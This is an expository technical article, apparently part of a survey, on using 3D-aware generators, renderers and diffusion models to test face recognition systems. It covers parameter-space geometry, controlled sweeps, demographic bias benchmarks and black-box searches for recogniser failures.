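*Efficient Geometry-aware 3D Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) presents EG3D, a GAN that takes the camera pose as an input and calculates the view from there. A StyleGAN2 network produces three square grids of numbers, set at right angles to one another like a floor and two walls. To describe a point in space, the program projects it onto each grid, reads 32 numbers from each, and averages the three sets. A small network turns the average into a density and a set of features that include colour. For each pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera and adds up the features along it, giving more weight to dense regions. A final network enlarges and refines the picture.

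All views rendered from the same three grids show the same 3D head. But according to *NeRF-GAN Distillation for Efficient 3D-Aware Generation with Convolutions* (2023), the viewpoint is also an input to the mapping network, which helps determine the grids. Changing this input can alter the face, so a user who wants to show one person from several angles should keep it fixed and move only the rendering camera.

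EG3D learns from single-view photographs of faces and needs a camera pose for each one. Automatic detectors estimate these poses, and *Real-Time Radiance Fields for Single-Image Portrait View Synthesis* (2023) describes the estimates as noisy. As with GIF, the angle a user requests is only as reliable as those estimates. Checking the generated image with the same detector could miss errors that the detector also made in the training poses.

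EG3D's only named control is the viewpoint, while the latent code determines expression, age and lighting. Later generators add some of the missing controls. *FaceLit* (2023) builds on EG3D to make faces that users can relight. *Learning to Generate Conditional Tri-plane for 3D-aware Expression Controllable Portrait Animation* (2024) feeds expression parameters into a generator that, like EG3D, uses three grids.

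Moving the camera also differs from turning the head, because it leaves the light on matte skin unchanged. EG3D's camera control can therefore test a recogniser on changes of viewpoint, but not on the changes of shading that usually occur when a head turns.

### Guiding a diffusion model with a 3D face

*Data Synthesis with Diverse Styles for Face Recognition via 3DMM-Guided Diffusion* (Mi, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) combines a diffusion model with DECA. Its generator, MorphFace, also takes 236 numbers for shape, expression, pose and camera, skin texture, and lighting. It renders them as three maps, which show surface direction, skin colour without lighting, and the face with both colour and lighting. A small network condenses the maps into a vector of 512 numbers, which guides the denoising together with an identity embedding from a face recogniser. The diffusion model supplies the hair,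 background and fine skin detail.

Unlike a simulator, MorphFace uses the shape and colour coefficients for style and the embedding for identity, so the coefficients can conflict with the embedding. Mi and colleagues found that identity was more consistent when the shape coefficients stayed close to those of the person's reference image.

The two kinds of guidance also matter at different stages. Pose and lighting emerge early in the denoising, while the details that identify a person appear later. MorphFace therefore strengthens the style guidance in the early steps and the identity guidance in the later ones. At each step, the network estimates the noise once with both guiding vectors and once with one of them blank, and the program combines the estimates:

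ε = (1 + s) ε(both) − s ε(one blank), with s = 0.5.

This pushes the image away from what the network would make without that guidance.

Mi and colleagues measured variety with a score that rises as images of one person become more diverse, and identity with the average cosine similarity between those images.

| Guidance strengthened | Variety | Identity similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.608 | 0.37 |
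| Identity only | 0.575 | 0.51 |
| Style only | 0.687 | 0.35 |
| Both, at different stages | 0.642 | 0.45 |

Strengthening one alone weakened the other, but strengthening both at different stages improved both scores. Real photographs of the same person in the training collection had an average similarity of 0.52, so MorphFace's images of one person still resemble each other less than real photographs do.

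Training recognisers on generated faces gives an indirect indication of how realistic the faces are. Recognisers trained on half a million MorphFace images averaged 93.32% accuracy on five collections of real photographs. Those trained on DigiFace, which uses renderings of a 3D model directly, averaged 83.45%, and those trained on a similar number of real photographs averaged 94.79%. The variety of the training images also affects accuracy, so realism may explain only part of the difference.

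Dai and colleagues directly report control errors for their model, Face-MakeUpV2, which takes a text prompt, a reference photograph for identity, and a shading map. The map shows how a FLAME head with the chosen shape, pose and lighting would look without skin colour. In one test they combined the identities from 50 photographs with the pose and lighting from 50 others, making 2,500 images. They compared the results with two earlier models that use maps of facial landmarks to control pose.

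| Model | Pose error | Lighting error | Identity similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstantID (2024) | 0.107 | 0.3682 | 0.408 |
| Face-MakeUp (2025) | 0.160 | 0.0255 | 0.650 |
| Face-MakeUpV2 | 0.075 | 0.0056 | 0.656 |

The new model more than halved the pose error of its predecessor, Face-MakeUp, and cut the lighting error by 78%. InstantID already followed pose better than Face-MakeUp, so the improvement in pose over InstantID is smaller, at about 29%. The lighting comparison is uneven because landmark maps contain no information about light.

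A fairer test of the shading map removed it and left the rest of the model unchanged. On 400 portraits from the website Unsplash, each with 20 prompts, the pose error rose from 0.045 to 0.205 and the lighting error from 0.118 to 0.282. This is good evidence that the map improves control. The size of the remaining error is less clear because the description of the metrics does not include a unit or the program that estimated pose and lighting. The same model's lighting error was 21 times higher in this test than in the one with 50 identities, so figures from different tests are not comparable.

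A list of numbers can also guide a generator, in place of a rendering. *ID-Consistent, Precise Expression Generation with Blendshape-Guided Diffusion* (Paraperas Papantoniou and Zafeiriou, 2025) controls expression with 55 numbers: 50 FLAME expression coefficients, 2 for the eyelids and 3 for the jaw. In a test on 5,000 images of 1,000 people, the average squared error in the expression coefficients was 0.696, compared with 1.076 for a model guided by FLAME renderings and 1.250 for one guided by action units. GIF, however, had worked much better with renderings than with a list. The new model controls only expression and differs from the other models in other ways, so the two results do not show which form of guidance is better in general.

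SMIRK, a program similar to DECA, labelled the training images, supplied the target expressions and measured the results, so an error shared by all three steps could go unnoticed here too. Two other checks did not use SMIRK to judge the images. In a study with 37 participants, the new model received 72% of the votes for the closest match to the target expression. An emotion classifier detected the intended emotion in 46.6% of the new model's images, which is still less than half, compared with 35.9% and 23.5% for the other two models. The new model is probably the most accurate of the three.

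A diffusion model can also generate a face once and leave changes of view to a renderer. Lin, Mehraban and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pain in 3D* to make 82,500 images of 2,500 synthetic people. They gave a diffusion model a text prompt with the person's age, gender and ethnicity, and a depth map of a FLAME head, which records the distance from the camera to each point. The model produced a realistic neutral face, which another program converted into a texture for the 3D head. They then changed the expression, rendered the head from several viewpoints, and used a diffusion model to fill in the background and complete the hair. All of a person's images use the same head and neutral texture, which should keep the face more stable than generating it afresh each time. The hair and background may still vary between images, because the diffusion model adds them after rendering.

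### The four kinds of generator compared

| Generator | Control | Realism | Identity stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renderer | Exact settings for the 3D face, pose, light and camera | Low: no hair, little skin detail | The 3D face stays identical when only pose, light or expression changes |
| GAN with directions found afterwards | A direction and a step without a unit; other attributes may change too | High for small steps, with severe changes in appearance after large ones | The face can drift, especially after large steps |
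| GAN with built-in controls | GIF: 3D face settings, with errors of 3 to 6 mm as measured by DECA; EG3D: camera pose only | High, but GIF often fails in profile | GIF: shape and style can stay fixed, but the network redraws the face; EG3D: one 3D head serves all views if its grids stay fixed |
| Diffusion guided by a 3D face | 3D face settings, which the image follows approximately | High, with detailed skin and hair | Depends on an identity embedding; average similarity of 0.45 in MorphFace, against 0.52 in real photographs |

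## How do steps in the parameters correspond to changes in the image?

All four kinds of generator turn a list of numbers into an image, but changing those numbers by a given amount does not always change the image by the same amount. Turning the head by 10° can change the image a lot from one starting position and only a little from another. Testers need a way to measure these differences to know how finely to sweep a parameter or what a random sample covers.

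### The length of a step

Treat the image g(θ) as one long vector of pixel values. The Jacobian, J, is a table of slopes with a row for each pixel value and a column for each parameter. Each entry is the rate at which one pixel value changes as one parameter changes. A small step dθ changes the image by approximately J dθ, and the length of that change is

‖J dθ‖ = √(dθᵀ JᵀJ dθ).

The matrix JᵀJ determines how much the image changes for a small step in the parameters. It has one row and one column per parameter, and it usually differs from one parameter setting to another.

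How much a parameter step changes the image depends on which parameter changes and on the starting values. For example, if a pixel's brightness is albedo times light, ρL, then J is the pair (L, ρ), the derivatives of brightness with respect to albedo and light. At an albedo of 0.4 and a light of 1.0, raising the albedo by 0.1 brightens the pixel by 0.10, while raising the light by 0.1 brightens it by 0.04. At an albedo of 0.8 and a light of 0.5, the same steps brighten it by 0.05 and 0.08, respectively.

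Yaw is just as uneven. Suppose the tip of the nose is 12 cm in front of the axis on which the head turns, and the camera is far away. Turning the head from 0° to 10° moves the tip 2.1 cm across the picture, but turning it from 80° to 90° moves it only 0.2 cm. An ear moves slowly at first and fastest near profile. The change in the whole picture therefore depends on which features are moving and how strongly they contrast with what is behind them.

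In learned generators the differences are far larger. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, measured how much steps in latent space change the image in several GANs. They used a distance based on the early layers of an image-recognition network, which approximates how different two pictures look to people, rather than raw pixel differences. At each latent code they found the direction in which a step changes the image most, then the most effective direction at right angles to it, and so on. The squared effects spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude, so equal steps along the strongest and weakest directions changed the image by amounts that differed at least 300-fold. In one StyleGAN2 face generator, 7 of the 512 directions in Z space accounted for 99% of the sum of the squared effects, compared with 153 in W space, where steps are therefore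 more even.

Wang and Ponce also showed such steps to 185 people, using four image generators, two of which produce faces. For the ten strongest directions, 93.5% reported seeing a change, compared with only 48.5% for the ten weakest, even though the steps in the weak directions were 5 to 10 times longer. Trying a few random directions would not reveal this difference, because each one mixes strong and weak directions and so has a middling effect.

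The weak directions also make angles between controls harder to interpret. Adding a weak direction to a control barely changes the control's effect on the image but changes its angle to every other control, so two controls at a wide angle can have similar effects. This may be one reason StyleGAN's age control added glasses even though it was almost at right angles to the glasses control.

Meaningful changes don't have to follow straight lines either. *Mask-Guided Discovery of Semantic Manifolds in Generative Models* (Yang, Rokeby and Snelgrove, 2021) searches StyleGAN2 for curved paths of codes that change one region of a face, such as the mouth, and leave the rest alone. It uses simulated springs to keep neighbouring codes the same distance apart, but the images may still change by unequal amounts from one code to the next.

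### Different settings, same image

Different parameter values can produce the same image. An albedo of 0.4 under a light of 1.0 gives a brightness of 0.4, and so does an albedo of 0.8 under a light of 0.5. If a recogniser fails on that image, we could say that it fails on darker skin or that it fails in dim light, and we can't tell from the image alone which description is better. DECA confuses skin colour with lighting for the same reason.

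In practice, some clues help separate the effects of albedo and lighting. Doubling the albedo of a whole face would also double that of the eyes and lips, possibly beyond what the face model allows, and a visible background gives more information about the light. A pair of renderings of the same person also helps, because both have the same skin colour. If the head is in the same position in both, any difference in brightness comes from the lighting.

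Shape and light can be confused in a similar way. Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille (1999), in *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity*, started from the fact that a shallow relief carving can look fully three-dimensional from the front. Let f(x, y) be the depth of a surface at each point of the picture. They replaced it with

λ f(x, y) + μx + νy, with λ > 0.

A λ below 1 flattens the surface, and μ and ν add a slope. For any such change, a matching change to the albedo and light sources leaves the image exactly the same, including the shadows.

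The proof is short. Write b for the surface normal multiplied by the albedo, and s for the direction and strength of a lamp. The brightness of a lit matte point is b · s. If G is the matrix that carries out the change of shape, the new surface has G⁻ᵀb in place of b, and the new lamp is Gs. Their product is

(G⁻ᵀb) · (Gs) = bᵀG⁻¹Gs = b · s,

so the brightness does not change. The albedo has to change because the length of G⁻ᵀb generally differs from that of b.

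This holds exactly for matte surfaces, distant lamps and a camera without perspective, and approximate versions are also convincing. Belhumeur and colleagues rendered heads at 0.5 to 1.5 times their true depth, moving the lamp to match but leaving the albedo unchanged. The shapes were indistinguishable from the front, and only a large turn of the head revealed the differences in depth.

A simulator that defines identity by shape and colour counts two heads that differ in either as different people, even if their frontal images are identical. Every recogniser will give identical images the same embedding, so a test on pairs of different people will record a false match that is not caused by an error in the recogniser.

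### Edges, corners and creases

A smooth manifold has a tangent plane at every point, and J provides this flat approximation. Sets of images often have no tangent plane. *The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds* (Wakin, Donoho and colleagues, 2005) proves this for images with sharp edges that move as a parameter changes.

Suppose an edge of length ℓ separates two regions whose brightness differs by c. Moving the edge sideways by δ changes a strip of area ℓδ, so the distance between the old and new images is c√(ℓδ). Dividing by the step size gives c√(ℓ/δ), which grows without limit as δ shrinks, so the image has no finite rate of change.

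Pixels and blur soften edges, so J does exist in practice, but it depends on how sharp the image is. Wakin and colleagues calculated that halving a small blur tilts the tangent plane by about 27° for a moving disk. A slope measured with a tiny step also predicts the effect of a large step poorly. For example, moving a sharp edge four times as far only doubles the pixel distance.

Blur does not remove the corners in the manifold that appear when one part of an object hides another. A cube seen face-on shows only one side. Tilting it forwards reveals a different side from tilting it backwards, so the image changes differently and no single slope describes both changes. Wakin and colleagues found five directions of change at this view, although the cube had only three ways to rotate. They found four directions when two sides were visible, and three when three sides were visible. A turning head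 could produce similar corners, for example at the angle where the bridge of the nose begins to hide the far eye.

Many learned generators produce a set of images with creases instead. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) explains that a network built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, produces a set of images made of flat pieces joined at their edges. J is constant within each piece and can jump at a join. Measuring the distance between successive images in a sweep is therefore safer than relying on the slope at one setting.

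### Recovering pose and light from the images

Adding up short distances between images can recover the parameters that produced them. *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford, 2000) demonstrated this with a method called Isomap. Its input was 698 rendered images of one face, each 64 by 64 pixels, without the pose and lighting settings used to render them. Only the left-right pose, the up-down pose and the direction of the light varied between images.

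Isomap linked each image to its six nearest neighbours by pixel distance. For images farther apart, it found the shortest route through these links and added up the lengths of the links. It then placed the images in a space of few dimensions so that the straight-line distances matched the route lengths as closely as possible. Three dimensions were enough, and they correlated with the true settings at 0.99 for left-right pose, 0.90 for up-down pose and 0.92 for lighting. Principal component analysis, which uses straight-line distances between all images, did not detect that there were three parameters.

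The experiment is good evidence that a rendered face has a simple low-dimensional structure when few things vary. It does not show that equal turns of the head change the image equally, because two quantities can be highly correlated without changing at a constant rate relative to each other. Between −75° and 75°, for example, an angle and its sine have a correlation of 0.997, even though one degree changes the sine almost four times as much near 0° as near ±75°. The method also needs dense sampling, and covering 62 parameters as densely as these 698 images cover three would take nearly 10⁵⁹ images.

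### Pixels, embeddings and human judgement

Isomap builds its routes from pixel distances, but a test of face recognition depends on distances between embeddings. If J_f is the Jacobian of the recogniser, a step dθ moves the embedding by about J_f J dθ. In a good recogniser, this movement is small when dθ changes the pose or light and large when dθ changes the person. Pixel distance often follows the opposite pattern, since turning the head changes most of the face while a different nose may change only a small patch.

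Human judgement of similarity is another measure of the distance between faces, and the relevant one for testing whether an edited face still looks like the same person. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, compared human judgements with distances inside six neural networks that had the same basic design but different training. Two learned to identify people, one from Basel renderings and one from photographs. Two others learned to compress and reconstruct faces, again one from renderings and one from photographs. The fifth learned to infer the settings that produced a Basel rendering, and the sixth learned to classify everyday objects.

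Each of 864 participants arranged sets of six face pairs by how different the two faces in each pair looked. Some pairs were random, and Guo and colleagues optimised others so that the networks would rank them differently, because networks with quite different training can rank random pairs almost identically.

| Faces | Closest to people on random pairs | Closest to people on optimised pairs |
|---|---|---|
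| Basel, frontal | No significant difference | All except the identification and reconstruction networks trained on renderings |
| Basel, heads turned 45° apart | Inferring settings; identification from renderings; reconstruction from photographs | Inferring settings; reconstruction from photographs |
| StyleGAN3 | Identification from photographs | Identification from photographs; object classification |

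When all the results were pooled, three networks performed best, with no statistically significant difference between them: the one that inferred settings, the one that identified people from photographs, and the object classifier. All six networks matched participants far less closely than was possible given how much participants differed from one another. Guo and colleagues trained only one kind of network for each task. The network that inferred Basel settings also did best on Basel faces, so its training on such faces may explain part of its success.

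Therefore, no network's distance measure can replace human judgement across generators. The participants also ranked how different the faces were, but did not decide how large a difference makes a face a different person.

### How sampling sets the failure rate

Uneven steps also affect tests that sample parameters at random. If a tester draws yaw uniformly, as many samples fall between 80° and 90° as between 0° and 10°, even if the image changes more in one range than in the other. With several parameters, the generator scales a small volume of settings by √det(JᵀJ). Uniformly drawn settings therefore produce images that are sparse where this factor is large and dense where it is small.

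Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022), in *MaGNET*, corrected for this without changing the generator. They drew latent codes in proportion to the factor, which spreads the images evenly over everything the generator can make. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* reports that, with StyleGAN2, the correction produced 41% more male faces, as classified by Microsoft software.

An even spread over possible images still differs from the mix of faces that a camera at a bank or border would capture. Polarity sampling favours rare images even more strongly. *Diverse Rare Sample Generation with Pretrained GANs* (2024) reports that this method produces more varied faces, but they are often unlike any in the real data.

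An average failure rate therefore belongs to a recogniser and a sampling distribution together. According to *FairStyle* (2022), 20% of StyleGAN2's faces wear glasses, close to the 22% in its training photographs. Suppose a recogniser fails on 10% of faces with glasses and 1% of faces without. Its average failure rate on StyleGAN2's faces is

0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 1% = 2.8%.

If half the faces wore glasses, the same recogniser would fail on 5.5%.

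Testers can report failure rates separately for each condition, so that others can recalculate the average for their own mix of conditions. The recalculation requires an estimate of how common each condition is where the system will be used, and it can't account for conditions that the test never sampled.

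## What does varying one attribute at a time reveal?

A controlled sweep, which changes one setting in steps and holds the face and all other settings fixed, gives a separate accuracy for each step. For N people and a setting t, this is

A(t) = (number of people recognised correctly at t) / N.

Plotting A(t) against t shows where the recogniser starts to fail. A total score averages this curve, so it can be almost the same for a flat curve and one that drops sharply at the ends.

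### Accuracy across pose and light

In their study of dataset biases, Kortylewski and colleagues used sweeps to test how networks handle poses and lighting missing from their training images. For each of 30 simulated people, they varied only the yaw, the direction of a lamp and the background. The two networks, AlexNet (2012) and VGG-16 (2014), are now mainly of historical interest. They also had a simpler task than face verification, which was to pick which of the 30 people an image showed, so guessing would succeed 3.3% of the time.

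A small difference in average accuracy can conceal a large drop at particular angles. Two copies of AlexNet were trained on the same number of images, one with all yaw angles equally represented and the other with mostly near-frontal faces. On a test that covered all angles evenly, they scored 99.98% and 99.23%. The first copy's accuracy was nearly constant across angles, while the second's dropped significantly at extreme angles. The test used 33 angles, spaced 5.6° apart from one profile to the other, so the 0.75-point gap in the average amounts to about 25 points summed over all angles. If all of that fell on the two profile views, the second copy would score about 12 points lower on each.

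In other experiments they removed parts of the range from the training images altogether. The table gives total accuracy over the full range.

| Training images | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Yaw from −45° to 45° | 77.6% | 85.9% |
| Yaw from −90° to 0° | 81.8% | 86.9% |
| Yaw of −45° and 45° only | 51.8% | 70.5% |
| Yaw of −45°, 0° and 45° only | 69.3% | 81.9% |
| Frontal faces, light from one side only | 95.6% | 93.7% |

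In the first row, 17 of the 33 test angles lay inside the trained range, where both networks did well. If they made no mistakes there, AlexNet averaged about 54% accuracy on the wider angles and VGG-16 about 71%. With three training angles, VGG-16 recognised every face between −45° and 45°, while AlexNet still failed between the trained angles. Neither network did well far outside its trained range.

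Missing light directions mattered much less, though Kortylewski and colleagues caution that this may be because the simulator produced no hard shadows.

In the experiments so far, all 30 people had the same gaps in their training images. In real collections, one person's photographs may be mostly frontal and another's mostly from the left. To imitate this, Kortylewski and colleagues trained the networks on images of half the people only at angles from −90° to 0° and the other half only from 0° to 90°, so that the training set as a whole covered every angle. A network that had learned how turning changes faces in general could have applied what it learned from one group to the other. But both networks did only slightly better than when all 30 people were shown over the same half of the range. Penalising large network weights, which discourages memorisation, made no significant difference.

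A later experiment suggests that this weakness depends on the training images. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) tested objects instead of faces, including rendered cars and photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable. They withheld some combinations of object and viewpoint from training and varied how many of the others the training images covered, keeping the number of images fixed. Accuracy on the withheld combinations rose substantially as the training images covered more combinations. In the left-right split, each person's missing angles formed one continuous range, so a more mixed set might have produced better results for faces too.

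### Sweeps that start from a photograph

Kortylewski and colleagues repeated two of their experiments on real photographs and saw similar patterns, but their sweeps otherwise used rendered faces without hair. *MorphGAN* (Ruiz, Theobald and colleagues, 2020) edits photographs of real people instead. It fits a FLAME head to one photograph, changes a pose or expression setting while keeping the head's shape, and renders the result in grey. A GAN then combines this rendering with the original photograph to draw the same person with the new pose or expression. The GAN trained on about a million pairs of frames from 13,000 videos, with the same person in both frames of a pair, so that the second frame could serve as the correct answer.

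Each sweep varied one of five settings: yaw, jaw opening, smile, lip pucker or eyebrow height. A recogniser was first trained further on two frames of each of 150 people from other videos. It was then tested on 21 generated versions of every frame, or 6,300 images per setting. Turning the head reduced accuracy from over 80% to about 46%. The three mouth settings reduced it by up to 7 percentage points, and eyebrow height by about 2.

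The size of each drop depends on how far the attribute was varied, so these figures do not establish that pose matters more than expression in general. The program multiplied each photograph's own setting by a range of factors, rather than changing it in steps of a fixed number of degrees or millimetres. Ruiz and colleagues attribute the small effect of the eyebrows to how little varying them changes the image.

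The GAN could also have caused some of the errors by altering the face, or it could have made the test too easy. Training penalised the GAN for differences between generated and real faces, as measured by a recognition network. That network was trained on the same photo collection as the recogniser under test, so the two might rely on similar features.

Ruiz and colleagues checked the sweeps by retraining. For each setting, they chose real training frames close to the person's average and real test frames spread over the person's full range. If adding generated frames to the training set improved accuracy on the test frames, they counted this as evidence of the weakness found in the sweep. The gains and drops below are in percentage points.

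| Setting | Drop in the sweep | Gain with one real photo per person | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw | Over 34 | 4.1 | 2.2 | −0.3 |
| Lip pucker | Up to 7 | 8.8 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Smile | Up to 7 | 6.9 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Jaw | Up to 7 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Eyebrows | About 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

With one real photo per person, adding frames from four of the settings produced clear gains. Adding eyebrow frames produced almost none, which suggests that extra images alone did not cause the improvement. Yaw had by far the largest drop but a smaller gain than any of the mouth settings, so the gains don't follow the order of the drops. With three real photos per person, the benefit nearly disappeared. The retraining results therefore support the broad finding that pose and mouth movements matter, but they don't confirm the effect sizes measured in the sweep.

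### Matched faces across demographic groups

The same method can test whether software works less well for some groups of people. Collections of photographs are poorly suited to this because the groups in them usually differ in several ways at once. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from software that classifies gender. On portraits of members of parliament, such software made the most errors on dark-skinned women. But hair length in these portraits was correlated with skin colour, and almost no light-skinned women had short hair.

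One study used StyleGAN2 to make 1,000 sets of eight faces, with each set combining light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and a male or female appearance. People then rated the faces, because the generator did not always produce the intended attributes. On these images, hair length, age and facial hair had significant effects on the error rate of two gender classifiers, while skin colour had a negligible one. A developer relying on real portraits might have added more dark-skinned women to the training set, when it needed more short-haired women and long-haired men. These results are for gender classification and don't extend to face recognition.

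Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, applied the approach to face verification. They selected 100 random faces from EG3D and moved each one through latent space to make six versions: a man and a woman who looked Black, East Asian or White. For each of these 600 faces, they changed one attribute at a time:

- EG3D's camera control set the pose to 15° or 30° on either side.
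- A separate neural network added light from above, below, left or right.
- Directions in latent space made the face younger or older, and made it frown or smile.

This produced 12,000 pairs meant to show one person and 36,000 meant to show two people of the same group. Because the faces did not belong to real people, Liang and colleagues asked nine people to rate each pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different". They discarded the two highest and two lowest ratings, averaged the other five, and used a cut-off on this average to decide whether the pair counted as one person. Two other cut-offs gave the same overall trend.

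They tested three recognisers and reported the error rates as curves over all thresholds. All three recognisers made the fewest errors on White faces overall. The details varied with the attribute:

- **Pose:** There were large differences by race, and one recogniser did especially badly on Black women.
- **Lighting:** The groups were fairly close, although one recogniser did worse on Black and East Asian women.
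- **Expression:** All three did best on White men.
- **Age:** All three did worst on Black men.

*CounterFace* (Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues, 2024) later calculated error rates at a single threshold from the released images, using another version of one of the recognisers. The table shows the false non-match rates at that threshold, which was set to give a false match rate of 0.1% on a separate collection of generated faces.

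| Attribute changed | East Asian women | East Asian men | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 73% | 95% | 94% | 74% | 78% | 82% |
| Lighting | 79% | 65% | 52% | 72% | 61% | 54% |
| Age | 22% | 29% | 27% | 32% | 22% | 35% |
| Smile | 38% | 30% | 50% | 44% | 41% | 23% |

White men have the lowest error rate for smiles, as in the original study, but the highest for age. The ranking of groups therefore depends on the recogniser, the threshold and the labels. Liang and colleagues used human judgements to decide which pairs showed one person, while Ramesh and colleagues counted every edited version as the same person. The two studies also differ in their data, because the paper describes 10,200 images and the release contains 19,200.

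The pose errors are also too high to be plausible estimates for real photographs. In NIST's evaluation, the median developer's algorithm rejected 3.85% of same-person pairs with heads at least 45° apart, even at a far stricter false match rate. An older recogniser explains part of the difference, but the threshold and the generated images probably contribute too. The table shows more clearly that results differ between studies than that any particular group is at a disadvantage.

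### Did anything else change?

Varying one parameter identifies a cause only if nothing else that affects the recogniser changes with it. With a renderer, the tester can change one setting and hold the others fixed. But turning the head under a fixed lamp also changes the shading on the face, so the test measures both effects together unless the tester moves the lamp with the head.

Learned generators also have entanglement. When Balakrishnan and colleagues lengthened men's hair, the generator often added a beard. When they changed dark-skinned men into women, it tended to add earrings, which a gender classifier could use as a clue. They corrected for changes that people had recorded by fitting a regression. In its simplest form, this is

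e = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + noise,

where e is the classifier's error on an image and each x is 1 if the image has a certain attribute and 0 if it does not. For their results they used a version suited to errors that lie between 0 and 1. The coefficient β₁ estimates the effect of the first attribute alone under three conditions. The effects must add up as the formula assumes. The formula must include every other attribute that matters, which failed for earrings because nobody had recorded them. And it must leave out anything that the first attribute itself influences. If making a face older turns its hair grey, for example, including hair colour would hide part of the effect of age.

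Ramesh and colleagues instead rejected edits that changed more than the intended attribute. They edited 20 attributes, such as beards and sunglasses, on generated faces from eight demographic groups, and used image-reading AI models to check the results. Of the 26,733 pairs with a successful and undistorted edit, more than half also had an unwanted change in another listed attribute, which left 11,821.

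They then tested six recognisers on both the strict set and a relaxed set that allowed other changes. For Amazon's recogniser, adding a thick beard to White men caused false non-matches in 2 of 75 strict pairs (2.67%) and 21 of 75 relaxed pairs (28%). But for AdaFace, an open-source recogniser, adding face masks to White men gave an error rate of 10.67% in both sets. Some of the increase for beards might also come from the beards themselves, because the checks recorded only whether a beard was present and the relaxed set could contain fuller ones.

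The strict set also contained some flawed pairs. For 95% of the pairs sampled in a survey, most respondents agreed that the two images showed the same person. But by their majority answers, just 63% of the pairs that the software had accepted differed only in the intended attribute.

Software that measures pose, expression or lighting cannot safely replace human judgement, because the shape of the face affects its readings. *MYSTIQUE* (2026), a study of transferring one person's facial identity to another's performance, compares images of different characters with identical expression, pose and lighting. The expression readings differed two to four times as much between two characters as between images of one character under two lightings. The lighting readings of two characters under the same light correlated at only 0.80. A tester who used such software to match a Black woman's expression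 to a White man's could therefore introduce a difference in expression.

### Changes that matter in combination

Single sweeps also miss failures that occur only when two attributes change at once. Suppose a recogniser accepts pairs with a similarity of at least 0.30, and two frontal images of one person score 0.70. Turning the head lowers the score by 0.25, to 0.45, and dim light lowers it by 0.20, to 0.50, so the recogniser still accepts the pair after either change alone. Even if the two effects simply add, making both changes lowers the score to 0.25, and the recogniser rejects the pair.

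The effects can also interact. With s₀₀ for the original score, s₁₀ and s₀₁ for the scores after each change alone, and s₁₁ for the score after both, the interaction is

s₁₁ − s₁₀ − s₀₁ + s₀₀.

It is zero in the example because 0.25 − 0.45 − 0.50 + 0.70 = 0. A negative value would mean that the combination lowers the score more than the two sweeps predict. Measuring s₁₁ requires an image with both changes.

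Ramesh and colleagues found that the effect of an attribute can depend on the person. On the strict set, a thick beard made Amazon's recogniser fail on 24% of East Asian men but on none of the Black men, 2.67% of White men and 4% of Indian men. The average over the four groups is under 8%, which understates the problem for East Asian men. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the recogniser's training photographs contained few bearded East Asian men. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that the gap in their gender classifiers' errors between male and female faces similarly depended on age. It was fairly steady for most adults but different for children and older people.

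The direct way to test how two parameters interact is to vary them together and plot accuracy over a grid. Kortylewski and colleagues did this for yaw and light, after training AlexNet on every yaw angle with light from one side only. Accuracy remained high across the grid, even for combinations of pose and light that were missing from the training images. The lack of hard shadows limits this result too, because such shadows would matter most on a turned head in harsh light.

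However, each added parameter multiplies the size of the grid. Liang and colleagues needed 17 images per face to vary four attributes one at a time (the original plus four changed versions per attribute). Covering every combination of the same settings would take 5⁴ = 625 images.

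## How does a search over simulator parameters find failures?

When a full grid is too large to render, a tester can search for failures instead. The search that Ruiz and colleagues built for their face simulator learns from earlier results.

### What counts as a failure

Let L(θ) be the loss at the parameter setting θ, a number that rises as the recogniser's answer gets worse. Some generators add random elements, such as a background, so one setting can produce many images. Ruiz and colleagues therefore look for a setting whose expected loss, its average over those images, exceeds a threshold T:

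E[L(θ)] > T.

Each run of the search stops at the first parameter setting that makes face recognition fail. It does not try to find the worst possible face, which would be much harder.

Both images in a pair show the same simulated person, so a suitable loss is 1 − s(θ), where s(θ) is the pair's cosine similarity. With a decision threshold of 0.298, the recogniser fails when this loss exceeds 0.702.

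The search chooses the person as well as the pose. Shu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner*, a forerunner that tested the recognition of everyday objects, kept each object fixed and searched only the camera and lighting settings. They then averaged the worst losses over N objects:

(1/N) Σ maxᵥ L(zᵢ, v),

where zᵢ is an object and v a set of viewing conditions. That average measures how badly a typical object can fare. A successful run by Ruiz and colleagues establishes only that some simulated person within the allowed ranges makes the recogniser fail.

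### Why treat the renderer as a black box?

If every calculation from the parameters to the similarity score is differentiable, the chain rule gives the slope of the loss for all the parameters at once, and the search can follow that slope upward. Ruiz and colleagues note that simulators in general are not differentiable, and they treat theirs as a black box. Their search uses only the settings it tries and the scores that result.

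The simulator did not require a black-box search, because it rendered faces with PyTorch3D, which *Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D* (2020) presents as a differentiable renderer. A black-box search has the advantage of working with any renderer, and with a commercial recogniser that returns only a similarity score.

A renderer's slopes can also be unreliable. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, moved and rotated 3D models of vehicles and street objects until an image classifier gave a particular wrong label. Random search succeeded in a median of 78% of trials. Estimating each slope by nudging a parameter up and down raised this to 92%, while using slopes from a differentiable renderer gave 32%. Alcorn and colleagues found the renderer's slopes surprisingly noisy, but caution that the 32% is not directly comparable with the other two figures. They used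 an early differentiable renderer, so the result is weak evidence about PyTorch3D.

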